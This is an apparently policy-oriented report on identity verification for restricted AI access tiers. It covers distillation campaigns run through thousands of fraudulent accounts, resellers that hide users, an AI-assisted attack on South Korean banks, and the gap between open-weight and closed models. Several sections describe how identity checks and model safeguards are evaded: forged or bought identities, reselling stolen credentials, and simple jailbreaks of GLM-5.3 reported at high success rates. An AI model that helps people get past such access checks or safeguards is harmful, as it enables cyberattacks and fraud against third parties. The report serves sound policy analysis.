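The number of people who need these programs also depends on how precisely the ordinary safeguards work, because more precise safeguards let more honest researchers work without applying. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad block on biology, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that waiting for a better one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. IntuitionLabs reports that an update in August reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent.

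### Three applicants

Suppose a lone bug hunter, a four-person testing firm and a power company all apply in late November 2026.

The bug hunter looks for flaws in other companies' software for the rewards those companies offer. At Anthropic, they can apply only for Defense Access, which requires a paid plan, a physical ID, a phone for a possible selfie and a description of their work. They should hear back in about two days. If approved, they can use Mythos, which about 40 organizations could use in April, to analyze malware and confirm that a flaw is real. Independent bounty research counts as internal use, so they don't need the approval for client work. But they can't write exploits, because that requires Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals. At OpenAI, the bug hunter can get Blue after setting up the physical key and passing the identity check.

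The testing firm breaks into clients' networks with their permission. It has no accreditation and no credit in the CVE list, so Anthropic asks for four other things:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

The firm must also meet the security conditions and have an Enterprise or API account. While it waits for Red Team Access, it can use Defense Access if it qualifies. Once approved for Red Team Access, it has to apply again to work for clients, which should take about another week. Since client work is its whole business, the firm cannot make much use of the first approval until the second application succeeds.

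OpenAI's rules are less clear for this firm. Members may test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but they may not use Daybreak for their customers, and the firm's work fits both descriptions. The firm would be wise to ask about the partner program before signing anything.

The power company probably needs less access than its importance suggests. Its security staff can get Defense Access through business verification. If it has its own testing team, it can apply for Red Team Access with a listing in its sector's registry and the evidence required of other in-house teams. It needs Specialized Access only if the team wants to attack systems such as the grid controls and Red Team Access blocks that work. Even with Specialized Access, Anthropic forbids physical damage. If the company hires outside testers, the testing firm should apply instead. With OpenAI, the company would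 start with Blue and seek Red for advanced assessments.

### How the tiers compare with NIST's levels

Neither company assigns its tiers a NIST level, and NIST has not rated them, so the table below is only an inference from the published requirements. The last column applies NIST's question about the harm an impostor could do.

| Access | Proof of a person's identity | Nearest level on that evidence | Level the harm suggests |
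|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense (individual) | One physical ID, possibly a selfie | 1 | 2 |
| Anthropic, Red Team | The same, from the person applying | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| Anthropic, Specialized | The same, plus anything the joint review adds | 1, perhaps higher | 3 |
| OpenAI, Blue (individual) | An identity check, typically a physical ID and possibly a selfie | 1 | 2 |

The levels in the middle column may be too low. If Persona reads the chip in a passport or checks a second piece of evidence behind the scenes, the process could reach level 2. The levels could also be too high, since even level 1 requires a comparison with credible records, and the companies' instructions don't describe one.

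Still, the proof of identity barely changes from one tier to the next. A person applying for permission to attack a power grid shows the same kind of ID as the bug hunter, and no published rule requires them to appear in person. The higher tiers require more evidence about the organization, stricter limits on who may use the model and tighter account security. Anthropic's published instructions for its higher tiers don't require the other users to show it ID individually. The company relies on their employer's background checks.

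NIST would allow some of this, because an agency may replace a required check with another safeguard that deals with the same risk. Public registries and company email addresses make it harder to impersonate a firm, but a physical key cannot reveal that the account's owner enrolled with a forged passport. Individuals have no employer to vouch for them, so their verification depends mostly on the ID check. It would be reasonable to ask them for a second document or a chip reading before giving them anything more dangerous than Blue or Defense Access.

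### Are small defenders at a disadvantage?

The checks favor large companies, though less than when Anthropic chose participants one by one. A large company already has certificates, managed devices and staff who can fill in the forms. Small firms have to buy or build these things, and independent researchers cannot apply for the higher tiers.

Under Anthropic's rules, an individual researcher with years of credits in the CVE list cannot get Red Team Access on the strength of that record, while a testing firm can meet the evidence requirement with one recent credit in its own name. In principle, the researcher could form a company, find another flaw and apply through the company, though it would still have to meet the security conditions and might not be approved. The rule against individuals therefore excludes honest freelancers more reliably than it excludes criminals who are willing to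 take these steps.

Individuals also get less help when something goes wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It apologized, but the users had to reapply under the current rules with no guarantee of regaining access. Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days.

The companies can fairly reply that the lower tiers cover most defensive work and that Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. Anthropic also accepts alternative evidence from small firms, and in August it announced $35 million in credits for organizations that help secure open-source software. Some defenders can benefit without using the model directly, through products that return a patch or a warning. None of this helps an independent researcher who needs to write an exploit to convince a software company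 that a flaw is serious. Opening Red Team Access to individuals who have a long public record and provide stronger proof of identity would fix the problem with little extra risk.

### Should companies judge their own customers?

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objects that Anthropic, a private company, was deciding on its own which critical infrastructure to defend first. He thinks the company was trying to act responsibly. But it has limited staff and expertise, and if it overlooks the software in a hospital, people who had no say in the decision will bear the consequences.

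The written criteria leave the companies plenty of discretion. Under the earlier October version of its instructions, Anthropic could refuse an organization because of the legal environment it operates in, or because its customers are mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies. These concerns are understandable, since such customers might pass the capabilities on or use them for attacks, but they are also political judgments. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, and neither company's program instructions offer an appeal to anyone outside the company.

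Anthropic also has a commercial conflict of interest. It sells its own code-scanning tool, which runs on Mythos, while deciding which other security companies may build products on the same model. No evidence has emerged that it has refused a competitor for this reason, but a refused competitor would have trouble finding out why.

The best reply is that somebody has to decide who gets access, and the developer can do it now. It knows what the model can do and can see how customers use it. If it waited for a public body to decide, it would have to keep defenders out or let everyone in until then. Customers refused by one company can also try the other, unless both apply the same rules.

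Anthropic's joint reviews with the US government involve an outside party, but they cover only the top tier, and the government has its own interests. An independent appeal would answer more of Schneier's objection. The developer could still make the first decision quickly, and a refused applicant could then ask someone with no product to sell to review the evidence.

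## How well do identity checks stop abuse?

Identity checks make some kinds of abuse slower and more expensive, but nobody has shown by how much. No AI provider appears to have published figures comparing abuse before and after it began asking for ID. The best evidence comes from a few incidents in 2026 and from industries that have checked customers' identities for much longer.

### Four effects and what they depend on

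An identity check can keep out known offenders, deter people who fear being traced, make it harder for banned users to return, and help investigators after an attack. A check that does one of these well may still fail at the others.

Identity checks can keep out a known offender only if the provider has caught that person before or has their name from a sanctions list or another company. The person must also apply under the same name or with the same face. A first-time offender isn't on any list, so someone who wants help with a single attack will usually pass.

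To be deterred, a would-be abuser has to expect that the provider will notice the misuse, that the name on the account will lead back to them, and that someone will punish them. Punishment is often unlikely when the abuser is in another country. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that the US often cannot enforce a prosecution against people abroad who distill American models, especially in China, even if it can identify them. Deterrence probably works best on people who live within reach of the law and have a job or reputation to lose.

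A ban keeps a user out if getting another identity would cost them more than the account is worth to them. The provider also has to detect the abuse in the first place and recognize banned users who return. A ban doesn't require an arrest, so it also works against users in other countries.

Investigators need a true name, or at least a real face or document that gives them a lead, and logs that still exist when someone discovers the attack.

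### How checks fail

Some applicants use false documents. According to ChinaTalk's *How to buy cheap Claude tokens*, AI services can now produce fake IDs realistic enough to pass verification on major platforms, and deepfake tools can pass remote face checks. Forgers can also invent companies. SiliconANGLE reports that the North Korean group Famous Chollima built fake firms, with AI-generated websites and email systems, to help its members get hired as IT workers. An offender who passes a check with a forged identity can get past any list of offenders and leave investigators with a false name, which may belong to an innocent person.

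Borrowed or bought identities are harder to detect because the document is genuine and the face is live. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes a gray market that sells access to American models to customers in China. Suppliers first try fake IDs. If those fail, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to complete the check. Better software for spotting forged documents won't stop this. Limiting each person to one account helps, since the agents then need a new recruit for every account. An investigator who traces the name on the account will find the recruit, who may know nothing about the buyer.

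Other abusers take over an account whose owner has already passed an identity check. In May 2026 an intruder broke into a company's cloud account and gained administrator rights. The cloud provider required customers to submit a form saying what they wanted to do with its AI models before it would unlock them, and the intruder filled it in under the victim's name. The campaign sent nearly 200,000 model requests in two minutes, according to the US cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike (2026). Secure logins and alarms for sudden surges in use would be more useful here than checking passports again.

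An intermediary can hide the user even if every document and login is in order, because the developer sees only the intermediary's account.

Some verified customers misuse access they obtained honestly. An employee of a real security firm may pass every check and then attack a network without permission. Identity checks cannot prevent this, but they help investigators most in these cases because the name on file is real.

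### How many honest people does a check refuse?

Even an accurate check can refuse many more honest people than abusers, because honest people are far more common. Suppose 1,000,000 people apply and 1 in 1,000 is malicious. A check that catches 80 percent of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 2 percent of the honest ones would stop 800 abusers and refuse 19,980 honest applicants, about 25 for each abuser stopped.

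These numbers are invented, since the providers don't publish their own. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Abusers stopped | Honest applicants refused | Honest refusals per abuser stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 800 | 19,980 | 25 |
| 1 in 100 applicants is malicious | 8,000 | 19,800 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 is malicious | 80 | 19,998 | 250 |
| The check catches only half of abusers | 500 | 19,980 | 40 |
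| The check wrongly refuses 0.2% of honest people | 800 | 1,998 | 2.5 |
| The check wrongly refuses 10.9%, as a service at NIST's limits might | 800 | 108,891 | 136 |

How well a check works depends heavily on the share of applicants who are malicious, and the provider can change that share by choosing whom to check. Suppose it first flags 10,000 accounts for suspicious behavior, of which 500 belong to abusers. The same check then stops 400 abusers and refuses 190 honest people, about one for every two abusers stopped. But the other 500 abusers never face a check. Anthropic's practice of checking accounts it has already flagged makes sense on these numbers, as long as the flags are reasonably accurate.

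The 80 percent figure is probably too high. An identity check catches people who lie about who they are or who appear on a list. If half of the abusers show their own genuine ID and have no record, the check can catch only the other half. If it catches 80 percent of those, it stops 400 abusers and refuses 50 honest people for each abuser it stops.

Retries also make the check less effective. If an abuser has a 20 percent chance of passing each time and the provider allows five independent tries, the chance of failing all five is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. The check then stops about 328 of the 1,000 abusers instead of 800.

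If the honest applicants' failures were also independent, almost none would fail five times. A blurry photo fits that assumption, but a damaged passport will fail every time. Suppose half of the honest failures are lasting ones. The check would then refuse 9,990 honest people after five tries, which is half as many as before but about 30 for each abuser stopped. A provider might therefore allow several attempts with the same document but treat a new document or a new face with more suspicion.

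Whether 25 refusals of honest people per abuser stopped is too many depends on how much harm each refusal does and how much the abuser would have done. If a refusal costs an honest person $100 in lost work, 25 refusals cost $2,500, and the check is worthwhile if each abuser it stops would have done more damage than that. If half of those abusers do the same damage with another company's model, the threshold doubles to $5,000. A check is therefore much easier to justify for a model that helps people break into banks than for one that mostly writes cover letters.

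### What the distillation campaigns reveal

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had run distillation campaigns against Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic found the campaigns by their behavior. DeepSeek's accounts sent identical patterns of requests in coordinated bursts. MiniMax's accounts moved nearly half their traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A request for careful data analysis that looks harmless on its own looks suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it.

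Anthropic also identified those responsible without identity documents. It used IP addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched data from the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. An ID check might have made these findings harder to dispute if the researchers had used their own names. If they had bought identities, the documents would have named unrelated people, but the metadata would still have linked the accounts to the laboratories.

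If Anthropic had required a different live person for every account, the campaigns would have needed about 24,000 willing people or convincing fakes. Nobody has published a reliable price for those. The nearest figure is for Worldcoin, which gives people a digital identity after scanning their eyes. ChinaTalk says iris scans sold for under $30 on the black market. At $30 each, 24,000 identities would cost $720,000, or less than five cents per exchange. A company that trains large AI models can afford that, though finding so many people would take time, and Anthropic would keep closing the accounts.

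Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, so at $30 each, the identities would have cost less than $30,000. Requiring a different person for each account is a serious obstacle only if the provider also limits how much each account can do. But even $30 might be too much for someone who wants a single account for petty fraud.

Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports on a letter in which Anthropic accused operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba of a later, larger campaign. They allegedly generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts from April 22 to June 5, 2026, or about 640,000 a day. Anthropic had begun asking selected users for ID and a selfie that April.

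The checks did not prevent a campaign of this size, but they may have kept it from being larger. Anthropic was checking only some users, and it is unclear from reports of the letter how many of the 25,000 accounts faced a check. The two disclosures are also hard to compare, because they involve different developers and Anthropic may have become better at detecting such campaigns. Both count only the abuse that Anthropic found.

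Gray-market prices may depend less on the cost of beating an ID check than on the tricks sellers use to keep prices low. After the checks began, ChinaTalk found that people in China could usually still buy Claude tokens, the units of text by which providers charge, at 10 percent of the official price. A shortage of verified accounts would be expected to raise prices, but Uren explains that sellers keep them down by collecting free sign-up credits, splitting one subscription among several customers, selling logs of their customers' conversations to model makers, and sometimes passing off a cheaper model as Claude.

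Providers already have data they could use to measure how well identity checks stop abuse. They could compare abuse on verified and unverified accounts with similar histories and levels of use, or measure how long banned users take to return. Because OpenAI required verification from some usage tiers before others in 2025, it could compare abuse in those tiers before and after the change. Providers could publish rough results without helping anyone evade a check.

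### How intermediaries hide the user

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is the fullest public account of how these campaigns reach American models. It sorts the clues to a campaign into four kinds: who makes the request, where on the network it comes from, what the prompt asks for, and how the account behaves over time. An ID check strengthens only the first kind.

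A developer can see all four when customers use its own API. When customers use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, Amazon sees all four, but Anthropic may see little or nothing because Amazon promises customers not to share their prompts and answers with model developers. If a campaign spreads its requests across a developer's API and two cloud platforms, each company sees only some of them. Verifying every direct customer would not fix this, though the cloud companies could run their own checks.

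Routing services such as OpenRouter can send requests under their own credentials, so traffic from a Chinese laboratory looks like any other OpenRouter traffic. The service holds records linking requests to customers but isn't obliged to share them. CNAS also thinks these services have weak incentives to look for abuse, since they earn more by processing more requests.

Users can also run routing software on their own machines, in which case no outside company holds any records.

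Transfer stations resell unauthorized access to American models. CNAS reports that the top reseller of Claude access has completed more than 50,000 transactions on Chinese shopping platforms. Another operator, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary business expenses, so bans cost it money but haven't stopped it from operating. An ID check that made each replacement account more expensive would raise that cost, and the seller could pass the increase on to customers or absorb it.

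Transfer stations mix distillation with ordinary requests for code and translations, which makes an account's behavior harder to interpret. But the model has to receive each prompt to answer it, so its operator can still look for suspicious requests without knowing who sent them. CNAS therefore puts much of its hope in companies sharing what they find with each other.

Much of the CNAS analysis of particular campaigns relies on information from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so it does not independently confirm their accounts. CNAS also scanned the internet for the software that transfer stations use and found unusual concentrations in Hong Kong and Singapore, but the scan could not show what the servers were doing.

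Some intermediaries sell stolen access. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen credentials for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. The service's customers used the models to make sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. Stricter identity checks on the rightful account owners would not have kept these customers out, because they were using other people's credentials.

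### The attacks on South Korean financial firms

Distillation needs many accounts, so the attacks on South Korean banks and other financial firms in September and October 2026 are a better test of whether an identity check would stop one person. Moon (2026), in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, reports that regulators confirmed hacking incidents at 16 financial companies, which exposed the personal information of roughly 100,000 people. It is not certain that one attacker was behind all of them.

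CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) linked a campaign against South Korean financial firms to an attacker who used ARTEX, a free Chinese tool that lets an AI model search for security flaws. Adam Meyers, who oversees CrowdStrike's investigators, said the AI did work that once required specialist skills and enabled everything this relatively unskilled attacker did.

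The attacker carelessly left evidence in folders that anyone could open. CrowdStrike linked the attacks to one network address and found one of these folders there, according to Coker's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026). A file in it led to a second server, where more open folders held histories of the attacker's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In one session, the user asked for help with a résumé. It included an age, an education and a location in the Chinese province of Guangdong, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026).

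CrowdStrike thinks these details likely belong to the attacker, a 26-year-old, but it cannot confirm the link, according to *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026). A man who answered a phone number in CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter. Anyone can put someone else's details in a résumé, so the files are a lead but don't prove who carried out the attacks.

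Whether an ID check would have stopped the attacker depends on which company ran it. ARTEX mainly used a model from DeepSeek, and Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) reports CrowdStrike's view that the attacker likely reached that model through a reseller. If so, a check by DeepSeek would have identified the reseller, not the attacker. The attacker also ran some sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code on models from Zhipu AI and xAI. It isn't clear which model was used in the remaining sessions, so even a perfect check at Anthropic might have affected only a small part of the campaign, or none of it.

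A check by every company and reseller in the chain might have done more. It probably wouldn't have blocked the attacker as a known offender, since no earlier record has come to light. It might have deterred them, although they left a résumé next to the evidence and so don't seem to have worried much about being traced. The clearest benefit would have been to investigators, who could have compared a verified name with the one in the résumé. They would still have needed cooperation from the reseller and, if the suspect is in Guangdong, from the Chinese police. The attacker could also have avoided the checks by running a model on their own computer.

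Better security at the banks would have been more reliable than identity checks, because it stops intruders regardless of which model they use or what name they gave to get it. The attacker got in through supporting systems for employees and loan brokers, which Meyers said had poor security.

### What other industries have learned

Banking has the longest experience with KYC, and researchers have tested KYC checks by posing as customers. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in which researchers, writing as fictitious consultants, emailed firms that set up companies for a fee. International rules require these firms to identify a company's real owner. In the first experiment, around 2011, the researchers approached firms 7,146 times. Of the firms that replied, 22 percent asked for no identification.

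In the first experiment, a customer would have had to approach about 11 firms, on average, to get an offer of an untraceable company. In the second, in 2020 and 2021, the number was about 10, although many countries had tightened their rules in between. The two sets of firms differed, so the small decline may mean nothing, but there was no sign of improvement. Customers would have had to approach more than 25 firms in offshore financial centers, compared with about 10 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

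In 2010, firms tended to comply more often in places with stricter rules on paper. But the United States did much worse than its rules would suggest. More than 40 percent of the American firms that replied offered a company without asking for ID.

Banks themselves were not much better at telling risky customers from safe ones. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed real shell companies and asked thousands of banks for accounts. Some companies had profiles that suggested corruption or terrorist financing, while others looked innocuous. The banks treated both kinds almost alike, and offering more money made little difference. The researchers suspect that banks follow routines instead of weighing each customer's risk.

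These experiments measured whether firms asked the right questions, not whether criminals could beat the checks or whether crime fell. The findings apply poorly to OpenAI and Anthropic, which can put every applicant through one automated process, but much better to resellers of AI access, which are numerous and, like the company-formation firms, lose a sale when they turn someone away. If a law required resellers to check users, similar undercover tests would be a good way to find out whether they did.

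SIM-card registration is closer to what AI companies do, because it ties an everyday service to a named person. Mexico introduced a national register in 2009 to combat extortion and kidnapping, and scrapped it about three years later after it had failed to help. In 2016 the GSMA, the trade body for mobile operators, concluded that there was no empirical evidence that mandatory registration directly reduces crime. Operators pay for registration, so they have a reason to be skeptical, and evidence is lacking partly because governments have rarely measured the effect. Phones are also easier to steal or lend than an account that requires a live face scan at every suspicious login.

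In 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge reported that verifying a fake online account by text message cost about 26 cents with an American number, 8 cents with a Russian one and nearly $5 with a Japanese one. Russia requires ID to buy a SIM card, so an ID requirement alone evidently doesn't make fake accounts expensive. A check with a passport and a selfie should cost more to beat than a text message, but these prices don't show how much more.

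From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify users' identities before they could post, in the hope of reducing abusive comments. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in August 2012, finding that illegal posts had not fallen meaningfully and that users had moved to foreign sites, which the rule did not cover.

The comparison with AI is loose, because an insulting comment is public and often impulsive, while a criminal's request to a model is private and may be part of a plan. The move to foreign sites is more relevant, because someone refused by one AI company can go to another. A check that only one or two companies require may therefore protect their models quite well but do much less to reduce total abuse.

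## Do checks matter when similar models can be downloaded?

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with the right hardware can download and run the model without opening an account. If such a model does the same job as Claude or GPT, an identity check at Anthropic or OpenAI looks pointless, because anyone who fails it can download the open-weight model instead.

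That conclusion assumes that the open model is about as capable as the one behind the check. It also assumes that the abuser can afford to run the open model, knows how to use it, and can remove any safeguards it comes with.

### How far behind are open models?

At the start of December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models, whose developers don't release the parameters. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took each open model's score on a combined index of tests and found when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

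Other measurements put the overall gap at four to eight months. In May the research group Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that the gap had averaged four months since January. That same month the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which is part of NIST and tests models for the government, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2, released in June by the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), performed about as well as a closed model from the previous December.

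The choice of tests explains some of the spread. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, so three months may be too low an estimate for real work.

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyberattacks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 with older closed models on short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. The newest estimate, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* in October, is six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

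| Measured by | When (2026) | Open model | Subject | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall | 3 |
| Raschka | December | Amazon Ergo | Overall | 6 |
| Epoch AI | May | Average of the best since January | Overall | 4 |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

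Biology is missing from the table because neither government institute appears to have published a biology gap measured in months. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an estimate by the nonprofit SaferAI that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind the frontier in cyber and biology. In December 2025 the best models already beat PhD-level experts by up to 60 percent on open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. If SaferAI is roughly right, open models have probably reached that level by now.

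An average gap can also hide a skill that the open model lacks entirely. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

GLM-5.3 followed within weeks. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested it on the same set of flaws, and it built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's parameters less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic sells a competing product and has an interest in making an open rival look dangerous, but Barry also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open models for cyber capabilities.

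### Can an abuser actually run one?

GLM-5.3 has about 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Even at half a byte each, the parameters would take up 350 gigabytes of memory, about eleven times the capacity of a 32-gigabyte graphics card for a home computer.

Paying another company to run the model is much cheaper. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus. But the abuser then has an account with a company that could keep logs or ask for ID. Avoiding an account means buying expensive hardware or waiting for a smaller model. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the best models within a year. A criminal group with its own servers may therefore have a substitute after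 a few months, while someone with a gaming computer waits up to a year.

Lack of skill is becoming less of an obstacle for attackers. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so a real one should be harder to attack. The attacker in the South Korean bank case was relatively unskilled and combined a free hacking tool with models that other companies hosted.

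Safeguards on downloadable models are weak. In Anthropic's analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic estimates that removing them costs about $1,200, according to Vonk. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, the testers just asked again. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

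### How much harm can a check prevent?

A simple formula puts a ceiling on what a check can achieve:

harm prevented ≤ harm rate × share of abusers stopped × months until an open substitute arrives

The harm rate is the damage abusers would do each month with the new model beyond what they could do with the tools they already have. The number of months is the time until abusers can use the substitute, so it depends on their hardware and skill as well as the substitute's test scores.

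Suppose abusers would do $10 million of extra damage a month and the check stops 40 percent of them, as in the earlier example where half had genuine ID and no record. The check then prevents at most $10 million × 0.4 × 3 = $12 million of damage if the gap is three months, and at most $48 million if it is twelve.

| Case | Harm rate per month | Share stopped | Months | Most the check can prevent |
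|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month gap | $10 million | 40% | 3 | $12 million |
| Twelve-month gap | $10 million | 40% | 12 | $48 million |
| An equal open model already exists | $10 million | 40% | 0 | $0 |
| Nearly all abusers pass the check | $10 million | 1% | 3 | $300,000 |
| The model adds little to existing tools | $50,000 | 40% | 3 | $60,000 |

The dollar figures are invented, but they show that any one of the three factors can bring the answer close to zero, however large the other two are. At $100 each, the roughly 20,000 wrongful refusals in the earlier example would cost $2 million, which is a reasonable price in the first two cases but not in the last three.

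The actual benefit will usually be below the ceiling. Some of the people a check stops will use another company's closed model or a slightly weaker open one. Others will wait three months and then do the same damage.

The gap also reopens with each new model. A check on a model from April may be useless by September, but by then the company has probably released a better model with no open equivalent yet. A permanent check can therefore keep preventing harm even if each model is exclusive for only a few months.

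### What can defenders do with a few months?

The formula gives every month equal weight, but the first months after a new capability appears are probably the most dangerous, because nobody has yet fixed the flaws it can find. Keeping attackers out then is more useful than doing so later. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

Participants in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used that time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Fixing such flaws also reduces the damage attackers can do after the open model arrives, a benefit the formula leaves out. If abusers would then do $10 million of damage a month, and the repairs cut that by 10 percent for a year, the repairs would prevent another $12 million of damage. That would double the value of the three-month delay.

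The repairs help only if they reach users quickly. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out what each fix repaired and built exploits for six releases, for about $1,000 each. Loading a web page would have been enough to let an attacker read files on the victim's computer. Until users receive the update, a published fix can help attackers as well as defenders, so a company that finds flaws faster also has to deliver its updates faster.

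A few months' notice is probably less useful in biology. There is no equivalent of a software patch for people, and new vaccines and stockpiles usually take longer to prepare than the gap between models. The case for delay there depends more on how much damage a single attack could do.

### Do checks push abusers out of sight?

The provider of a hosted model has logs, so it can notice an attack in progress, close the account, and sometimes warn the victim or the police. A name on the account helps with those warnings. Nobody can take these steps when the model runs on a private machine, and the developer cannot withdraw the parameters once it has published them.

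An identity check could therefore increase the number of active abusers. Suppose it drives away 40 abusers. Without the check, the provider's monitoring would have permanently stopped 12 of them, and the other 28 would have carried on. If all 40 find an open model that works for them, the check has increased the number of active abusers from 28 to 40. If only 10 do, it has reduced the number to 10. In this example, the check helps as long as fewer than 70 percent of those it drives away find a substitute.

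Pushing abusers to open models does the most damage when monitoring would have led to an arrest or a timely warning, which is fairly rare when the abuser is abroad. It does less damage when the provider would only have banned them, because a banned user can download an open model too.

Nobody seems to have measured how many abusers switch to downloadable models. In June, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with attacks, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). They may have turned to it because of its weak safeguards or its price, so this isn't evidence that ID checks made them switch.

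It is also unclear how much damage the open models are doing. By October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's parameters, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks this weakens the case for banning them. The lack of attributed attacks is some reason to think the harm rate is lower than Anthropic fears. But a month is a short time, and a model on a private server leaves no logs for investigators.

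### Does distillation shorten the gap?

A company that gets past the check and distills Claude may release an open substitute sooner, so a check that slows distillation can delay that substitute. If it lengthened a three-month gap to four months, the ceiling in the example would rise from $12 million to $16 million.

It is uncertain how much distillation contributes. Anthropic accused Moonshot and other companies of distilling Claude, but that doesn't establish how much of the ability of Moonshot's Kimi, the leading open model, came from distillation. Developers can also make fast progress in ways that an ID check at Anthropic can't prevent. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) says the company improved the new model's hacking by letting it practice in controlled environments.

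The developer of an open model can lengthen the gap by delaying the release of its parameters. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic. On the figures above, a half-month delay that stopped 40 percent of abusers would prevent at most $2 million of harm. Z.ai did not want a longer delay. According to Baptista and Chen, it argued that small security teams and developers of open-source software should also have advanced defensive tools.

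### Everyday models and the restricted tier

For everyday work, the argument against checks is mostly right. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agent tasks as the closed models that companies pay for. Open models have long been good enough to help someone write scam emails. Closed models give that person no extra help, so asking every customer for a passport would burden many honest people to prevent very little harm.

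A company may still have other reasons to check its ordinary customers. Sanctions law applies whether or not a substitute exists. Distillers want the best model's answers, so an open model three months behind is a poor substitute.

The restricted tier differs on two of the three factors. The harm rate is higher, because these programs allow work such as writing exploits, and open models are six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, according to the latest measurements. The check also affects far fewer people, since most customers never need the looser safeguards.

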